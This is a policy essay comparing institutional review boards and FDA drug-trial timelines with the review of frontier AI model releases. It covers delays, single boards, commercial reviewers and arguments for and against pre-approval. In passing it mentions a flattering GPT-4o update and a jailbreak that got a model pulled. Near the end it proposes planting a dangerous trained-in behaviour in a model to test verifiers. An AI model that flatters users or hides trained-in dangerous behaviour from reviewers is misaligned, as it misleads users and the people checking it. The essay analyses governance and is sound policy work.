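The Code of Federal Regulations' *IRB membership* (2020) requires at least five members with varying backgrounds, including a scientist and a non-scientist. Hyman (2007) notes in *The Pathologies of Institutional Review Boards* that at least one member must have no other tie to the institution and no immediate relative with one. One person can be both the non-scientist and the outsider, so four members of a university's five-person board can legally be its own employees. Members can't vote on their own projects, but they may vote on those of close colleagues. UK committees have up to 18 members, and at least a third must be lay people.

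A US board has to find that the researchers have minimised the risks, that the expected benefits justify the remaining risks, and that the choice of participants is fair. It also checks consent, privacy and, where appropriate, plans to monitor the results for signs of danger. Under the Common Rule, boards should not count the long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study produces. When reviewing a study of a dangerous virus, a board therefore considers the danger to the volunteers, but not the chance that somebody later misuses the findings.

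The board can approve a study, require changes or reject it. University officials may stop an approved study, but they may not allow a rejected one. US rules give the researcher no appeal to a higher board, but a UK researcher can have a second committee consider a rejected application.

The board keeps its authority after a study starts. Researchers need its approval for any change to the study, except one that removes an apparent immediate hazard to participants. It can suspend or end a study that breaks the board's conditions or causes unexpected serious harm. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), the institution must promptly report a suspension to its own officials, the agency concerned and the federal Office for Human Research Protections.

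### Deadlines in the United States and the UK

A drug trial in the United States needs both a review board's approval and the FDA's consent. The trial cannot begin until the board responds, but the FDA can consent by not responding. The sponsor, usually a drug company, files an application with the FDA, and the application takes effect after 30 days unless the FDA imposes a "clinical hold", under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011). HHS's *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), a plan to speed up early drug trials, describes the same limit as current.

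The 30-day rule works partly because the FDA can still impose a hold after the 30 days have passed. An official who is unsure on day 29 can also impose one then, so the deadline does not force the agency to let a worrying trial go ahead.

Some ethics boards wait for the FDA's 30-day review period to end before they start their own review, according to HHS. If such a board needs 60 days, the trial can't begin for 90. Starting both reviews on the same day would save a month without shortening either, though the board might have to review the trial again if the FDA demanded changes.

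UK ethics committees normally have 60 days to give an opinion. The clock stops while a committee waits for the researcher to answer its questions. Studies that raise no material ethical issues can use a faster route, called proportionate review, which aims for a decision within 21 days. A small group of members handles these applications instead of the full committee.

Amended regulations have set tighter time limits for reviewing UK drug trials since 28 April 2026. The medicines regulator and an ethics committee now review an application together and normally have 30 days to respond. If they ask questions, the sponsor has up to 60 days to reply, and the reviewers then have 10 days to decide. Under this timetable the reviewers have at most 40 days, but the application can take 100. For some lower-risk trials, the sponsor only has to notify the regulator, but the ethics committee must still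 approve the trial.

| Review | Time limit | If the reviewer misses it |
|---|---|---|
| US review board | None | The study waits |
| FDA, new drug application | 30 days | The trial may start if a board has approved it |
| UK committee, standard | 60 days, excluding time with the researcher | The study waits |
| UK committee, low-risk | 21 days | The study waits |
| UK committee, drug trials since April 2026 | 30 days, then 10 after any reply | The trial waits for the ethics opinion |

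### How long review takes

Silberman and Kahn (2011) write in *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards* that many researchers support ethics review and object only to burdens that add nothing to the protection of participants. Identifying those burdens first requires finding out what takes up the time.

One of the most detailed studies covers a single large hospital run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). Two analysts went through the records of all 103 new studies that researchers submitted to its ethics board between June 2009 and May 2011, and counted the calendar days from submission to final approval.

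| Tier | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt | 82 days | 16 to 437 |
| Expedited | 85 days | 23 to 631 |
| Full board | 131 days | 64 to 296 |

The lower tiers saved nearly seven weeks, but the median time for all three tiers was above the 60 days that expert panels recommend. Supposedly exempt studies took almost as long to review as expedited ones.

A larger study of ten VA boards suggests why. Across the 277 studies it sampled, review took an average of 112 days. Expedited reviews were 44 days shorter than full-board reviews, but exempt reviews were not significantly shorter. Exempt studies still had to go through a separate research committee, which can offset much of the time an exemption saves. When the analysts subtracted the committee's time, exempt reviews were 21 days shorter than full-board ones.

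The choice of board affected review time more than the risk tier did. After adjustment for the type of review, the slowest of the ten boards took about 101 days longer than the fastest. A researcher could expect an answer sooner on a risky study at the fastest board than on a low-risk study at the slowest. Hospitals outside the VA may be faster, because the VA has layers of approval that many universities lack.

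#### Time with the board and time with the researcher

In the same records from the single VA hospital, slow replies from researchers caused 80% of the extreme delays. A board can appear slow in the statistics because an applicant took four months to rewrite a consent form.

*Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval in the Implementation of an Improvement Research Study* (Patel, Stevens and Puga, 2013) measured the researchers' time and the boards' time separately for one hospital-improvement study that went through 14 boards. The local researchers took an average of 45 days to submit the application, and the boards took 14 days to approve it, about a quarter of the total. Preparation also took longer than approval in a genomics network described in *Ethical Considerations Related to Return of Results from Genomic Medicine Projects*. Its sites needed a median of 60 days to prepare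 an application and 32 business days to get it approved. The slowest approval took 90 business days, and one related study still had not been approved after seven months.

Boards may still cause some of the delay that these figures attribute to researchers. Patel and colleagues suspect that researchers were slow to submit because institutions interpreted the regulations differently and definitions were unclear. In *Chat-IRB?*, Porsdam Mann, Seah and colleagues (2025) blame understaffed offices as well as incomplete applications, and add that boards often explain poorly what they want changed. If a researcher spends three weeks working out what a board's unclear request means, the log counts that time as the researcher's.

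Contract negotiations can also delay trials. HHS estimates that ethics approval, contract negotiations and other requirements can add up to 13 months to a drug trial after the FDA's 30-day review, but it doesn't say how much of that time ethics boards take. HHS also cites evidence that hospitals can take well over 160 days to get a trial ready, and names budget and contract negotiations as key obstacles. If a hospital needs 160 days to agree a contract and its board needs 60 days over the same period, halving the board's time would not let the first patient enrol any sooner.

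### One study, dozens of boards

Before recent reforms, a US study at 40 hospitals often needed 40 ethics reviews. In 2006, Lee Green and colleagues described their attempt to run an observational study at 43 VA clinics under this system. The study used questionnaires and interviews, and they had designed it to qualify for expedited review.

Of 43 ethics boards, one exempted the study, 10 gave it expedited review, 31 sent it to the full board, and one rejected it as too risky. Approval took between 52 and 798 days, with a median of 286. The researchers spent about 4,680 hours on the process over 19 months, which is more than two years of full-time work for one person and averages 109 hours per site.

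About three quarters of the sites required at least one resubmission, mostly to change the wording of the consent form. Only 12% of sites asked for any change to the study's substance or procedure. Twelve sites requested provisions that would have increased the risk to participants, and two insisted on them. In this study, the extra reviews were very burdensome and, at a few sites, made the research slightly less safe.

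Other multi-site studies show a similar pattern. *The Cost of Institutional Review Board Procedures in Multicenter Observational Research* describes a study whose nine sites exchanged more than 15,000 pages with one another without substantially changing its essential procedures. When researchers sent one survey of medical students' quality of life to six boards in 2005, four chose expedited review and two chose full-board review. The committee stage took from 6 to 115 days.

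Review times also vary for riskier research. *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations* reports on two protocols that went to 34 boards in all. The boards took between 0 and 130 days to reach a final vote, with a median of 38.5 days, and none objected to either study. Some boards may have improved the plans during review, so the lack of objections doesn't prove the reviews useless. But the fastest and slowest boards reached the same decision, so it is hard to see what the slowest learned from the extra time.

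### The claim that delay costs lives

A slow review of a survey mostly wastes researchers' time. A slow review of a drug trial can be worse, because if the drug works, patients go without it for longer. In 2011, the physician Simon Whitney and the law professor Carl Schneider proposed a method for estimating how many of them die. It starts with a treatment that a trial has shown to save lives, then multiplies the lives it saves each year by the time that ethics review added:

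deaths from delay = lives saved per year × years of delay

If doctors adopt the treatment gradually over five years, and the delay moves all five years back by six months, the loss is still half a year of the treatment's eventual benefit.

RECOVERY, a British trial of COVID-19 treatments, illustrates the method. Its organisers enrolled the first patient in March 2020, nine days after drafting the protocol. On 16 June they announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, had cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. In late March 2021, about 280 days after the announcement, NHS England estimated that the drug had saved 22,000 lives in the UK, an average of 79 a day. If approval had taken 60 days longer, the formula gives about 4,700 more deaths (79 × 60) in the UK alone.

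That figure could be far too high or far too low. If the result had come exactly 60 days later, in mid-August, few British patients would have missed out, because hospitals had few COVID patients that summer. But a trial that started in mid-May would also have missed the April peak, when patients were easy to find, and might not have produced a result until the winter, when thousands of people were dying each week. The method assumes, wrongly in this case, that each day of review delays the result by a day and that each day of delay causes the same number of deaths.

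Critics of the method can also object to the choice of trials. Most trials don't discover anything that saves thousands of lives, and nobody knows in advance which will. An estimate for the whole system would have to average over all trials, which makes the harm from delaying a typical one much smaller, though not zero. The average should also include trials that show a common treatment to be dangerous, since ending a harmful practice early saves lives too.

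Another objection is that the board isn't to blame for those deaths if slow replies from researchers or a contract dispute held up the trial. A rival trial might also have found the answer at about the same time.

A more basic limit of the method is that it counts only the harm that review causes and doesn't subtract the deaths and injuries that boards prevent. Supporters of Whitney and Schneider can reply that the present system makes the opposite mistake. If a volunteer dies in an approved study, investigators will ask why the board allowed it, but nobody questions a board about 500 patients who die while it debates the wording of a form, because nobody can say which patients they were. Even conscientious board members will be too cautious if they respond to this pressure.

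The argument is strong enough to justify reviewing large trials of promising treatments first, because a few weeks' delay could plausibly matter more than anything the board is likely to change. It doesn't support any particular estimate of how many deaths ethics review as a whole causes each year.

### How much harm review prevents

A board prevents harm by rejecting dangerous studies or making them safer, and by deterring researchers from proposing studies that no board would accept. The deterrent effect may well be larger, but it leaves no record. Even rejections are hard to count, because the United States has no national database of them and boards make their decisions in private.

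A study like the one at Tuskegee would be almost unthinkable in the United States today. Nobody can tell how much of that is due to ethics review boards, because researchers' training, public attitudes, lawsuits and the rules on consent have also changed since 1972.

An experiment comparing harm under strict and lenient ethics boards would have to be very large. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 participants suffers serious, avoidable harm under a lenient board and 1 in 20,000 under a strict one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 470,000 participants under each kind of board. A strict board could therefore halve the rate of serious harm without anyone noticing.

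This is also why reassuring results from small studies don't mean much. *The Cost of Institutional Review Board Procedures in Multicenter Observational Research* concludes that its extensive reviews had no discernible effect on the protection of participants, and notes that nobody came to harm. But the study only observed people, so there was very little harm for a board to prevent. Its result is more useful for judging whether observational studies need nine reviews than for judging whether drug trials need review at all.

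Failures of ethics review suggest what good review could achieve. In 2001, Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old, died after inhaling the chemical hexamethonium in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University. The university's board had approved the study, but neither the board nor the researchers had found reports from the 1950s that linked the drug to lung damage. A more careful search might have saved Roche's life. Her death is an argument for better review, but it is also evidence that a respected board's approval does little to guarantee a study is safe.

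Haste may have been part of the problem across the system. *A Central Institutional Review Board for Multi-Institutional Trials* (2002) cites government inspectors who found that boards had to "review too much, too quickly, with too little expertise". Researchers were complaining about delay in the same years. Both complaints can be true, because a board that spends its meeting on the wording of 30 consent forms has less time to ask whether a drug damages the lungs.

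Ethics review boards had been a legal requirement in the US for nearly half a century by 2023. That year, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, recommended that HHS look for ways to measure whether the boards protect people effectively.

### What a single board saves

A study can avoid 43 separate reviews if one board reviews it and the other institutions agree to rely on that board's decision. In January 2018, the National Institutes of Health began requiring this for most of the multi-site studies it funds, and in January 2020 the revised Common Rule extended the requirement to most federally funded multi-site studies.

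Those agreements take work. *Factors Associated with IRB Review Time in a Non-Federally Funded Study* (2023) compares three ways of setting them up. Local officials may still have to check state law, staff training and conflicts of interest.

The saving therefore depends on the number of sites. Green's team spent 109 hours per site. If a single review took 200 hours and each reliance agreement took 20 (both invented figures), the total for 43 sites would fall from about 4,700 hours to 1,060, but the total for two sites would rise from 218 hours to 240. Requiring a single board for every study with more than one site will help large trials a lot but can make small collaborations slower, at least until institutions have standing agreements with one another. SMART IRB, a national agreement that institutions can join once and then use for many studies, is an attempt to provide these.

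A single board also removes the second opinions. Green's experience suggests that 43 opinions add little to the review of a questionnaire study, but a mistake about a dangerous drug would now affect every site. It would be sensible to use some of the saved hours to improve the single review by including specialists who know the drug or disease, though the rule doesn't require this.

FDA-regulated trials without federal funding are still the main gap. FDA (2022) proposed requiring a single board for them too. In June 2026, HHS was still "considering rulemaking", and in July Ropes & Gray's *HHS Operation TrialBlazer and the Future of US Clinical Trial Access Payment* (2026) treated the change as a proposal. But in August the Reagan-Udall Foundation (2026), a non-profit that supports the FDA's work, listed a "Single IRB Rule" under final actions and guidance. Because these accounts conflict,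 sponsors should check the regulation itself.

### Commercial boards

A sponsor that needs one ethics board for 40 hospitals will often hire a commercial one. According to GAO's 2023 report, commercial boards made up about 2% of US boards in 2021 but reviewed 48% of the drug research under FDA rules, up from 25% in 2012.

Commercial ethics boards, like any reviewers that depend on their clients' fees, have a reason to be lenient, and the same pressure makes them quick. University boards also have a conflict of interest, because the university wants the grant money its researchers bring in, but an unhappy researcher can't switch to a rival board as easily.

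GAO tested the review system in an undercover operation that it described at a congressional hearing in 2009. Its investigators invented a company and a medical device, a gel that surgeons would pour into a patient's abdomen after an operation. They sent a proposed study of the gel to three commercial boards. Two rejected it as unsafe, but the third, Coast IRB, approved it. Coast stopped reviewing studies within weeks of the hearing. The investigators also registered a fictitious board with HHS.

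Three boards are too few to estimate how often commercial reviewers make the wrong decision, and GAO didn't send the plan to university boards for comparison. The two rejections are often overlooked, but they are among the few direct pieces of evidence that boards stop dangerous studies, and they came from companies with a financial reason to approve the study. But a sponsor needs only one approval. If it can go from board to board until one agrees, participants get only as much protection as the weakest board provides.

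Regulators would have to find that board by inspection, and they inspect few boards. GAO reported in 2023 that the Office for Human Research Protections oversaw more than 2,300 boards and aimed for three or four routine inspections a year. At four a year, inspecting them all would take more than 575 years. The FDA inspected far more often, averaging 133 inspections a year for about 1,100 boards. GAO asked both agencies to assess whether they were inspecting enough.

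### Fewer renewals for low-risk studies

Boards used to review every continuing study at least once a year, even if researchers were only analysing existing data. The revised Common Rule dropped this requirement for most studies that qualify for expedited review, and for those that have finished everything except data analysis or routine follow-up. A low-risk study that runs for four years now needs three fewer renewals, so a university with 500 such studies would have 1,500 fewer to process.

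Ending annual review for lower-risk studies is probably the safest of the reforms. Researchers must still report serious problems and ask before changing anything, so the board loses a form on which they mostly reported that nothing had happened. The inspectors cited in 2002 had already found that review of continuing research was minimal and often perfunctory. The change frees time for riskier studies, though there is no good measure of whether boards have used it that way. Morgan Lewis noted in 2019 that the FDA was keeping annual review for the studies it regulates.

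### What COVID-19 showed about speed

RECOVERY's nine days suggest that careful ethics review does not have to take months. The trial randomly assigned very sick people to treatments, so it was far from the exempt tier. UK reviewers gave COVID studies priority over other work, dealt with questions immediately and considered applications without waiting for the next scheduled meeting. The organisers helped by writing a short protocol and a simple consent form. Much of the ordinary delay is time an application spends in a queue, which an agency can remove without reading any less carefully.

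Boards can't give every study priority, and in 2020 reviewers had more time than usual because many other trials had stopped enrolling. *A snapshot of U.S. IRB review of COVID-19 research*, by Taylor, Serpico and colleagues, describes how US boards also had to adapt. Faster review did not improve weak proposals. Researchers around the world launched many small COVID trials that could never have produced a clear answer, and these competed for patients with trials that could.

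### Changes under way in 2026

The pressure for speed now comes largely from competition with other countries. HHS complains that a drug trial in Australia can begin within 70 days of the final protocol. Under Australia's notification system, an ethics committee reviews the trial and the regulator mostly just receives notice. Cooley's *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials* (2026) describes proposals from both parties in Congress to test something similar. The Australian system makes the ethics committee more important, because there may be no second reviewer to catch its mistakes, though its American admirers sometimes present it as lighter regulation. Copying the system would be risky with review boards like those that GAO's inspectors were able to fool.

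FDA (2026) opened a smaller experiment to applicants on 15 September. In the version it proposed in June, approved hospitals and research companies would help sponsors prepare early trials and support ethics review while the FDA does its own work. The FDA would keep its power to impose a hold. Working in parallel would reduce the time spent waiting for one reviewer to finish before the next begins, and it would not require a change to the standard of protection.

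Porsdam Mann and colleagues propose using language models to check applications for missing documents and contradictions before a board sees them. They would leave the difficult judgements to people, and they call for pilot studies first. Because much of the measured delay comes from incomplete applications and slow corrections, this could save more time than asking the board to read faster.

HHS may also change the Common Rule itself. Gill (2026), in *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects*, reports that the department has given notice of a forthcoming rule on what counts as undue influence over vulnerable participants. Gill thinks it would weaken protections in the name of deregulation. Such a change would alter what reviewers must refuse, unlike a faster queue or a shared board.

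## What ethics review does and does not teach about model releases

An American ethics board can stop a study simply by not approving it, but most reviewers of AI models can't stop a release even if they object. As a result, ethics boards tend to hold up harmless questionnaires for months, while AI developers tend to release models before outside testers have finished.

### The five choices compared

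| Choice | US ethics board | US review of a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Research on people that a federal agency funds or the FDA regulates | The developer's own policy, or a secret government threshold for cyber capability |
| Reviewer | At least five members, one from outside the institution | The developer's staff, plus government and private testers it agrees to admit |
| Time | No federal limit | Days to weeks, with up to 30 days for the government |
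| Power | Approve, require changes, reject or suspend | Advise the executives who decide |
| Timeout rule | The study waits | The developer may release the model |

An ethics board's trigger for review is easier to apply, because a researcher usually knows whether a study involves people, while a developer has to test a model to learn whether it needs a full review. The board also has a list of findings it must make before it approves a study. AI reviewers have no agreed list, so even with an ethics board's legal power, they would still have to work out when to use it. Ziosi and colleagues list how to justify deployment decisions as one of the field's open problems.

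Drug law offers a useful model for the timeout rule because it has had one for testing drugs and another for selling them. If the FDA says nothing for 30 days, a company may start testing a drug on volunteers. Roots of Progress' *Who regulates the regulators?*, an essay by Jason Crawford, recounts that a 1938 law also approved a new drug for sale automatically if the FDA took more than 60 days to reply. In 1962, Congress extended that period to 180 days and ended automatic approval. The FDA's silence can now expose only a few closely watched volunteers to a drug, rather than millions of customers.

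A legislature could make the same distinction for models. If a reviewer missed its deadline, the developer could begin a staged release to vetted users but would still need the reviewer's decision before general release.

### Where the comparison breaks down

#### People who never agreed

A drug trial with 200 volunteers mainly endangers those 200 people. The ethics board knows roughly who they will be, and each of them can refuse. If a criminal uses Heron, the invented model from earlier sections, to shut down a hospital's computers, the patients may never have heard of the model. Ethics boards focus heavily on consent, which has no real equivalent in a model release.

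Ethics boards aren't designed to protect these bystanders. Under the Common Rule, they are supposed to leave out the long-range effects of applying new knowledge, which are most of what a release reviewer worries about. *ESR* (2021) describes how one university tried to fill this gap. The university's ethics board considered research on an algorithm outside its remit because no human was being studied, so the university set up a separate Ethics and Society Review and made it a condition of research grants. A frontier developer doesn't need a grant, but it may want government contracts, which could be made conditional on review in the same way.

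Boards also measure risk against a baseline that doesn't work well for model releases. Under the federal rules in the eCFR, a board counts only the risks the research adds, not those of treatments the patients would get anyway. A developer makes a similar argument when it says that rivals' models already pose the same danger. But proposing a study doesn't make a patient's usual treatment riskier, whereas each AI release raises the baseline for the next one. Five developers could therefore each describe the risk they add as small, even as the total grows.

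#### A few rivals in a race

The United States has more than 2,300 ethics boards and about five frontier developers. Carpenter (2024), in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that approval is more feasible with fewer producers, and suggests that much of future regulation may consist of laboratories monitoring one another. Amazon's report on Fable 5 was an early example. Amazon was an investor in Anthropic, but a competitor could use the same kind of report to get a rival's product suspended.

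Delay also has different consequences when developers are competing. Making every developer wait 30 days keeps them in the same order, at least within one country, but if officials hold one model for 60 days and approve another in five, they may decide which company leads the market. An unfair delay by an ethics board can deprive a scientist of credit for a discovery, but it rarely affects a whole industry. Equal treatment therefore matters more for models than for studies, and a fixed review period is safer than one that officials can set case by case.

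#### Stopping what has already started

If an ethics board suspends a trial after 50 of 200 patients have enrolled, it protects the other 150. Drug companies also start with small trials and expand them as evidence builds, while a popular AI model can reach hundreds of millions of people almost at once. The government could still withdraw Fable 5 because Anthropic kept the weights. Anthropic's two models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026).

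An ethics board can suspend a study, but nobody can suspend the use of a model once its weights are published. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing resident supervisors inside AI companies with the power to halt certain actions, much as bank supervisors can. It acknowledges that an open model leaves no company for a supervisor to work inside, so its developers would need some other form of independent challenge. The power to suspend is therefore worth copying for models that run on a company's servers, while open-weight models must rely entirely on review before release.

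### The argument from blame

Many people who have dealt with ethics boards or the FDA expect any approval body for AI to become slower and stricter with time. Crawford explains why with three premises about regulators:

1. People blame them for anything that goes wrong.
2. Nobody blames them for slowing or preventing progress.
3. Nobody gives them credit when they approve something that leads to progress.

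If all three are true, a regulator gains nothing by approving quickly and risks a great deal. Crawford adds a fourth premise, the ratchet. Officials tighten the rules after a disaster, and nobody later dares to loosen them because that would look like not caring about safety.

The essay's best evidence is a former FDA official's story about synthetic human insulin. In the early 1980s, the official's team was ready to recommend approval after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. A supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign, purely to avoid blame. If anything went wrong, the supervisor said, "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly".

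The other cases are weaker. Crawford writes that ethics boards worked well for almost 25 years, until a volunteer died in a 1998 asthma study at Johns Hopkins and the federal regulator shut down research there and at about a dozen other centres. The volunteer, Ellen Roche, died in 2001, after the regulator had already suspended research elsewhere, so her death can't have started the crackdown. The fear that followed may still have been real. Crawford also quotes the blogger Scott Alexander's estimate that ethics boards save "a tiny handful" of people a year and kill 10,000 to 100,000, but nobody has measured how many people the boards save.

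Lawsuits, by contrast, made environmental review in the United States slow. Federal agencies must describe the effects of major projects in a written statement, and opponents can sue if the statement lacks detail. Each case an agency lost raised the standard for the next. The 136 statements agencies finished in 2020 had taken an average of 1,763 days. Lawsuits could also slow AI review if a law let anyone challenge a release because the paperwork was incomplete.

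In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) reject the idea of a ratchet, writing that regulation has no single direction and that no systematic evidence shows one. The FDA now approves many drugs on early signs such as tumour size, without waiting to see whether patients live longer, and the revised Common Rule ended annual review for many low-risk studies. But one of their own examples fits the ratchet fairly well. European drug regulators used to be more lenient than the FDA and moved towards its stricter approach over time. The ratchet is better understood as a tendency that lawmakers can resist than as a fixed rule.

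#### Whether the premises hold inside companies

The first premise holds only partly for a developer's own reviewers. The public blamed OpenAI for the flattering GPT-4o update, but few outsiders could have named anyone who reviewed it. The other two premises mostly don't hold. Executives notice every week of delay because it costs them sales, and they give credit to people who release products. At OpenAI, they also appoint the safety advisers. A company reviewer who wants to keep everyone happy will therefore lean towards release.

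Crawford has a counterexample. Praveen Seshadri, who spent three years at Google after it bought his start-up, wrote that a minor change to a minor product needed at least 15 approvals. Yet Google released four models in seven weeks in the autumn of 2026. Google's advertising business was so profitable that slow launches did it little harm, but in AI it has strong competitors. This suggests that internal review becomes slow when a company is comfortable and rushed when it is racing competitors. Frontier developers are racing, so an outside designer should worry more about haste than about delay.

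#### Whether they hold for a government agency

The first premise holds strongly for government officials, who took Fable 5 offline within a day of hearing about a jailbreak. Experts later disputed how serious the jailbreak was.

The second premise is much weaker for AI than for medicine. A company whose model is blocked knows what it lost and can tell everyone, whereas patients who would have lived if a drug had arrived sooner never find out. When OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 on 26 June, Sam Altman posted, "Bad news: at the request of the US government". Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) notes that the government's approval for a broad launch was reported 12 days later. Industry pressure had already helped cut the proposed government review from 90 days to 30, whereas a ratchet would only have made review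 stricter.

The third premise is doubtful too, because a president who wants the country to lead in AI can claim credit for a successful launch. Officials therefore face pressure from both sides, and the balance may change suddenly. Before the first catastrophe, complaints from companies would make reviewers hurry, and the agency would be lenient. Afterwards, the public would demand to know who approved the model, and the agency would become so strict that it might block harmless models for years. That is arguably worse than being slightly too cautious all along.

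Governments can guard against this by choosing the rules in advance. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices fall by a preset amount, so that nobody has to decide in a panic. They also want any investigation after a disaster to judge the decision by what the reviewer knew at the time. A reviewer who had considered the evidence and answered warnings in writing would then have a defence, even if the model later caused harm. This weakens Crawford's first premise. Investigators would find it hard to maintain that standard after thousands of deaths, but a written record would at least show a fair investigator what the reviewer had known and considered.

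Crawford considers the review-and-approval model broken but leaves open what should replace it. The essay mentions liability, under which companies pay for the harm they cause, as one alternative, but doesn't call it a complete solution. A change in liability law in the early twentieth century pushed American factories to invest in safety, and injuries eventually fell by around 90%. Liability works best when victims can identify the cause and the company can afford to pay. Both conditions might fail for a pathogen designed with a model's help, so liability would work better alongside review than in place of it.

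### The case against approval before release

In 2026, Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was considering an order that would require AI models to be "proven safe" before release, as drugs are. In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, a response for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Castro raised objections about speech, speed, politics and foreign competition.

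Castro compares models with books and software, which Americans can publish without permission and answer for afterwards. Even the narrow rule that former security officials must submit their books for review has led to years of disputes. The comparison works well for a model that writes essays but badly for an agent that can break into a company's servers, because the danger comes from what the agent does. A law could require review only of dangerous capabilities, and not of the opinions expressed in a model's output.

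Castro notes that safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years. Nobody has seriously proposed anything close to that for AI, and a statute could limit reviews to a few weeks. Worry about delays is still reasonable, because a short legal limit does little to prevent them if the agency lacks staff and officials can ask for extensions.

The political objection is stronger. A government that must approve every model can punish a company it dislikes. The Cato Institute thinks the temptation is especially strong with AI because models produce speech, and it also expects the industry to capture the agency. The Center for American Progress, which usually disagrees with Cato about regulation, also fears that a government would use approval for political ends. It imagines an administration that secretly gives the Republican Party early access to a new model before an election and refuses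 it to the Democrats.

However, the Fable 5 order showed that officials can punish a company without any approval law. Sexton argues that the government already has a standing veto and that a statute would make it more predictable. Castro wrote before that order, when it was easier to believe that the government would have no control without formal approval. The Center for American Progress would let a president temporarily restrict a model, but only with public disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the decision. These limits answer much of the political objection if courts can act within days.

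Castro's last objection is that American rules won't stop foreign developers from publishing powerful models. This is correct, and it limits what approval can achieve. If open foreign models are six months behind, holding back a dangerous American model gains at most six months. Those months are useful if hospitals and power companies use them to repair their software, which Castro also wants. They help much less against biological weapons, where no quick repair exists.

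Critics of requiring approval mostly prefer voluntary testing. Castro would give CAISI more money, and the James Madison Institute cites a proposal for developers to share models with new capabilities a few weeks before release. This would need no new law and would be cheap and quick to set up. But Sexton points out that a developer can leave a voluntary scheme at any time, and the developer with the most alarming model has the strongest reason to do so.

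### The case for approval before release

Sexton notes that the United States already checks cars, medicines and nuclear plants before the public is exposed to them. The proposed law would keep a model off the market if it failed an independent review, though decisions would expire and, where possible, be reversible. Sexton concedes that the FDA can take years, sometimes decades, and that direct government control invites political interference.

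The best reply is that drug reviewers know what to look for. Carpenter and Ezell ask which conditions make drug approval work and whether AI meets them. They define approval regulation as mandatory testing combined with a regulator's power to refuse a product based on the results.

| Condition | Medicines | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| A clear product to approve | A particular molecule | A model that users can alter with further training or new tools |
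| Known companies | The company behind each drug registers with the regulator | A few large developers today, perhaps many more if training gets cheaper |
| Known harms | Decades of data on dangers such as liver damage | Some dangers that nobody has imagined yet |
| Visible tests | Hospitals, funders and regulators all know about a trial | A developer can test in private |
| Visible development | Insurers and doctors make secret sales difficult | Computing firms can notice a large training run, but not a small change |

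Carpenter and Ezell consider the third condition perhaps the most important, along with the difficulty of enforcing rules on testing and release. A trial can show that a drug damages the liver in 2% of patients, but no comparable trial can measure the chance that Heron helps someone start a pandemic. Testers can also miss a danger they never thought of. Before the 2008 financial crisis, officials ran stress tests that didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices.

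Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that these problems don't make approval impossible. Europe's notification rule has made development more visible since they wrote in 2024. They also identify two ways approval improves a company's behaviour. A regulator usually demands stronger evidence than the company would, so the company tests more. And a company that earns most of its money from new products has a strong reason to stay on good terms with the regulator that will judge its next one. This incentive could be unusually strong in AI, where a model may have a successor within weeks.

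Requiring tests doesn't guarantee that they happen, even for drugs. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, whose makers had promised 85 further studies. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled 26 of those promises. A regulator that approves a model on condition that the developer keeps testing it should therefore be able to withdraw approval automatically if the results don't arrive.

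Governments could also introduce approval gradually, which would give officials time to learn. The FDA spent three decades without the power to block a drug, and gained it in 1938 after a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests first requiring advance notice of large training runs, then a risk assessment, and eventually approval, as regulators do for rocket launches. But approval before training would rely on predictions, because the model couldn't be tested yet. Carpenter and Ezell also warn against relying on experience to improve regulation when the first failure could be a catastrophe.

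### What to copy, and where it might fail

#### Have someone else check exemptions

In ethics review, the board's staff usually confirm that a study is exempt, whereas AI developers mostly decide for themselves whether an update is too small to matter. An outside reviewer should check the developers' decisions against a running record of changes since the last full review.

The check could turn into another full review, as it nearly did at the VA hospital where exempt studies took almost as long as expedited ones. Random checks would help. Suppose a developer claims 30 exemptions a year and three of them are wrong. A reviewer who examines six at random has about a 50% chance of finding at least one of the wrong ones. That may be enough to deter a company if the penalty is a full review of every release for the next year. It isn't enough for published weights, which can't be recalled after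 a wrong exemption, so those releases shouldn't qualify for exemption.

#### Accept other countries' results

A developer that submits one model to American, British and European reviewers is like a researcher who submits one study to dozens of hospitals. The hospitals responded by relying on a single board. Governments could similarly accept each other's routine test results and spend their own time on dangers nobody else has examined.

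Unlike American hospitals, which follow the same federal rules and rarely keep secrets from one another, governments have different rules and often keep secrets. The US request that developers withhold models from UK AISI showed how easily cooperation can stop. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists as unsettled whether the secret US framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Foreign reviewers also can't check the results of classified tests.

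Separate AI reviews may also be less wasteful than separate ethics reviews, because two AI institutes may test for different dangers, whereas ethics boards mostly asked for different wording on the same consent form. Carpenter and Ezell think common standards matter more for AI than for drugs because AI's risks cross borders, but they worry that strict uniformity would stop countries from learning from each other's methods. It would therefore be better for institutes to share their test results than to issue a joint verdict.

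#### Test the paid reviewers

Government investigators once sent a fictitious medical device to three commercial ethics boards, and one approved it. An AI agency could test private verifiers the same way. It could train a dangerous behaviour into an open-weight model and have a cooperating developer submit the model under an invented name. A verifier that missed the behaviour would have to explain why.

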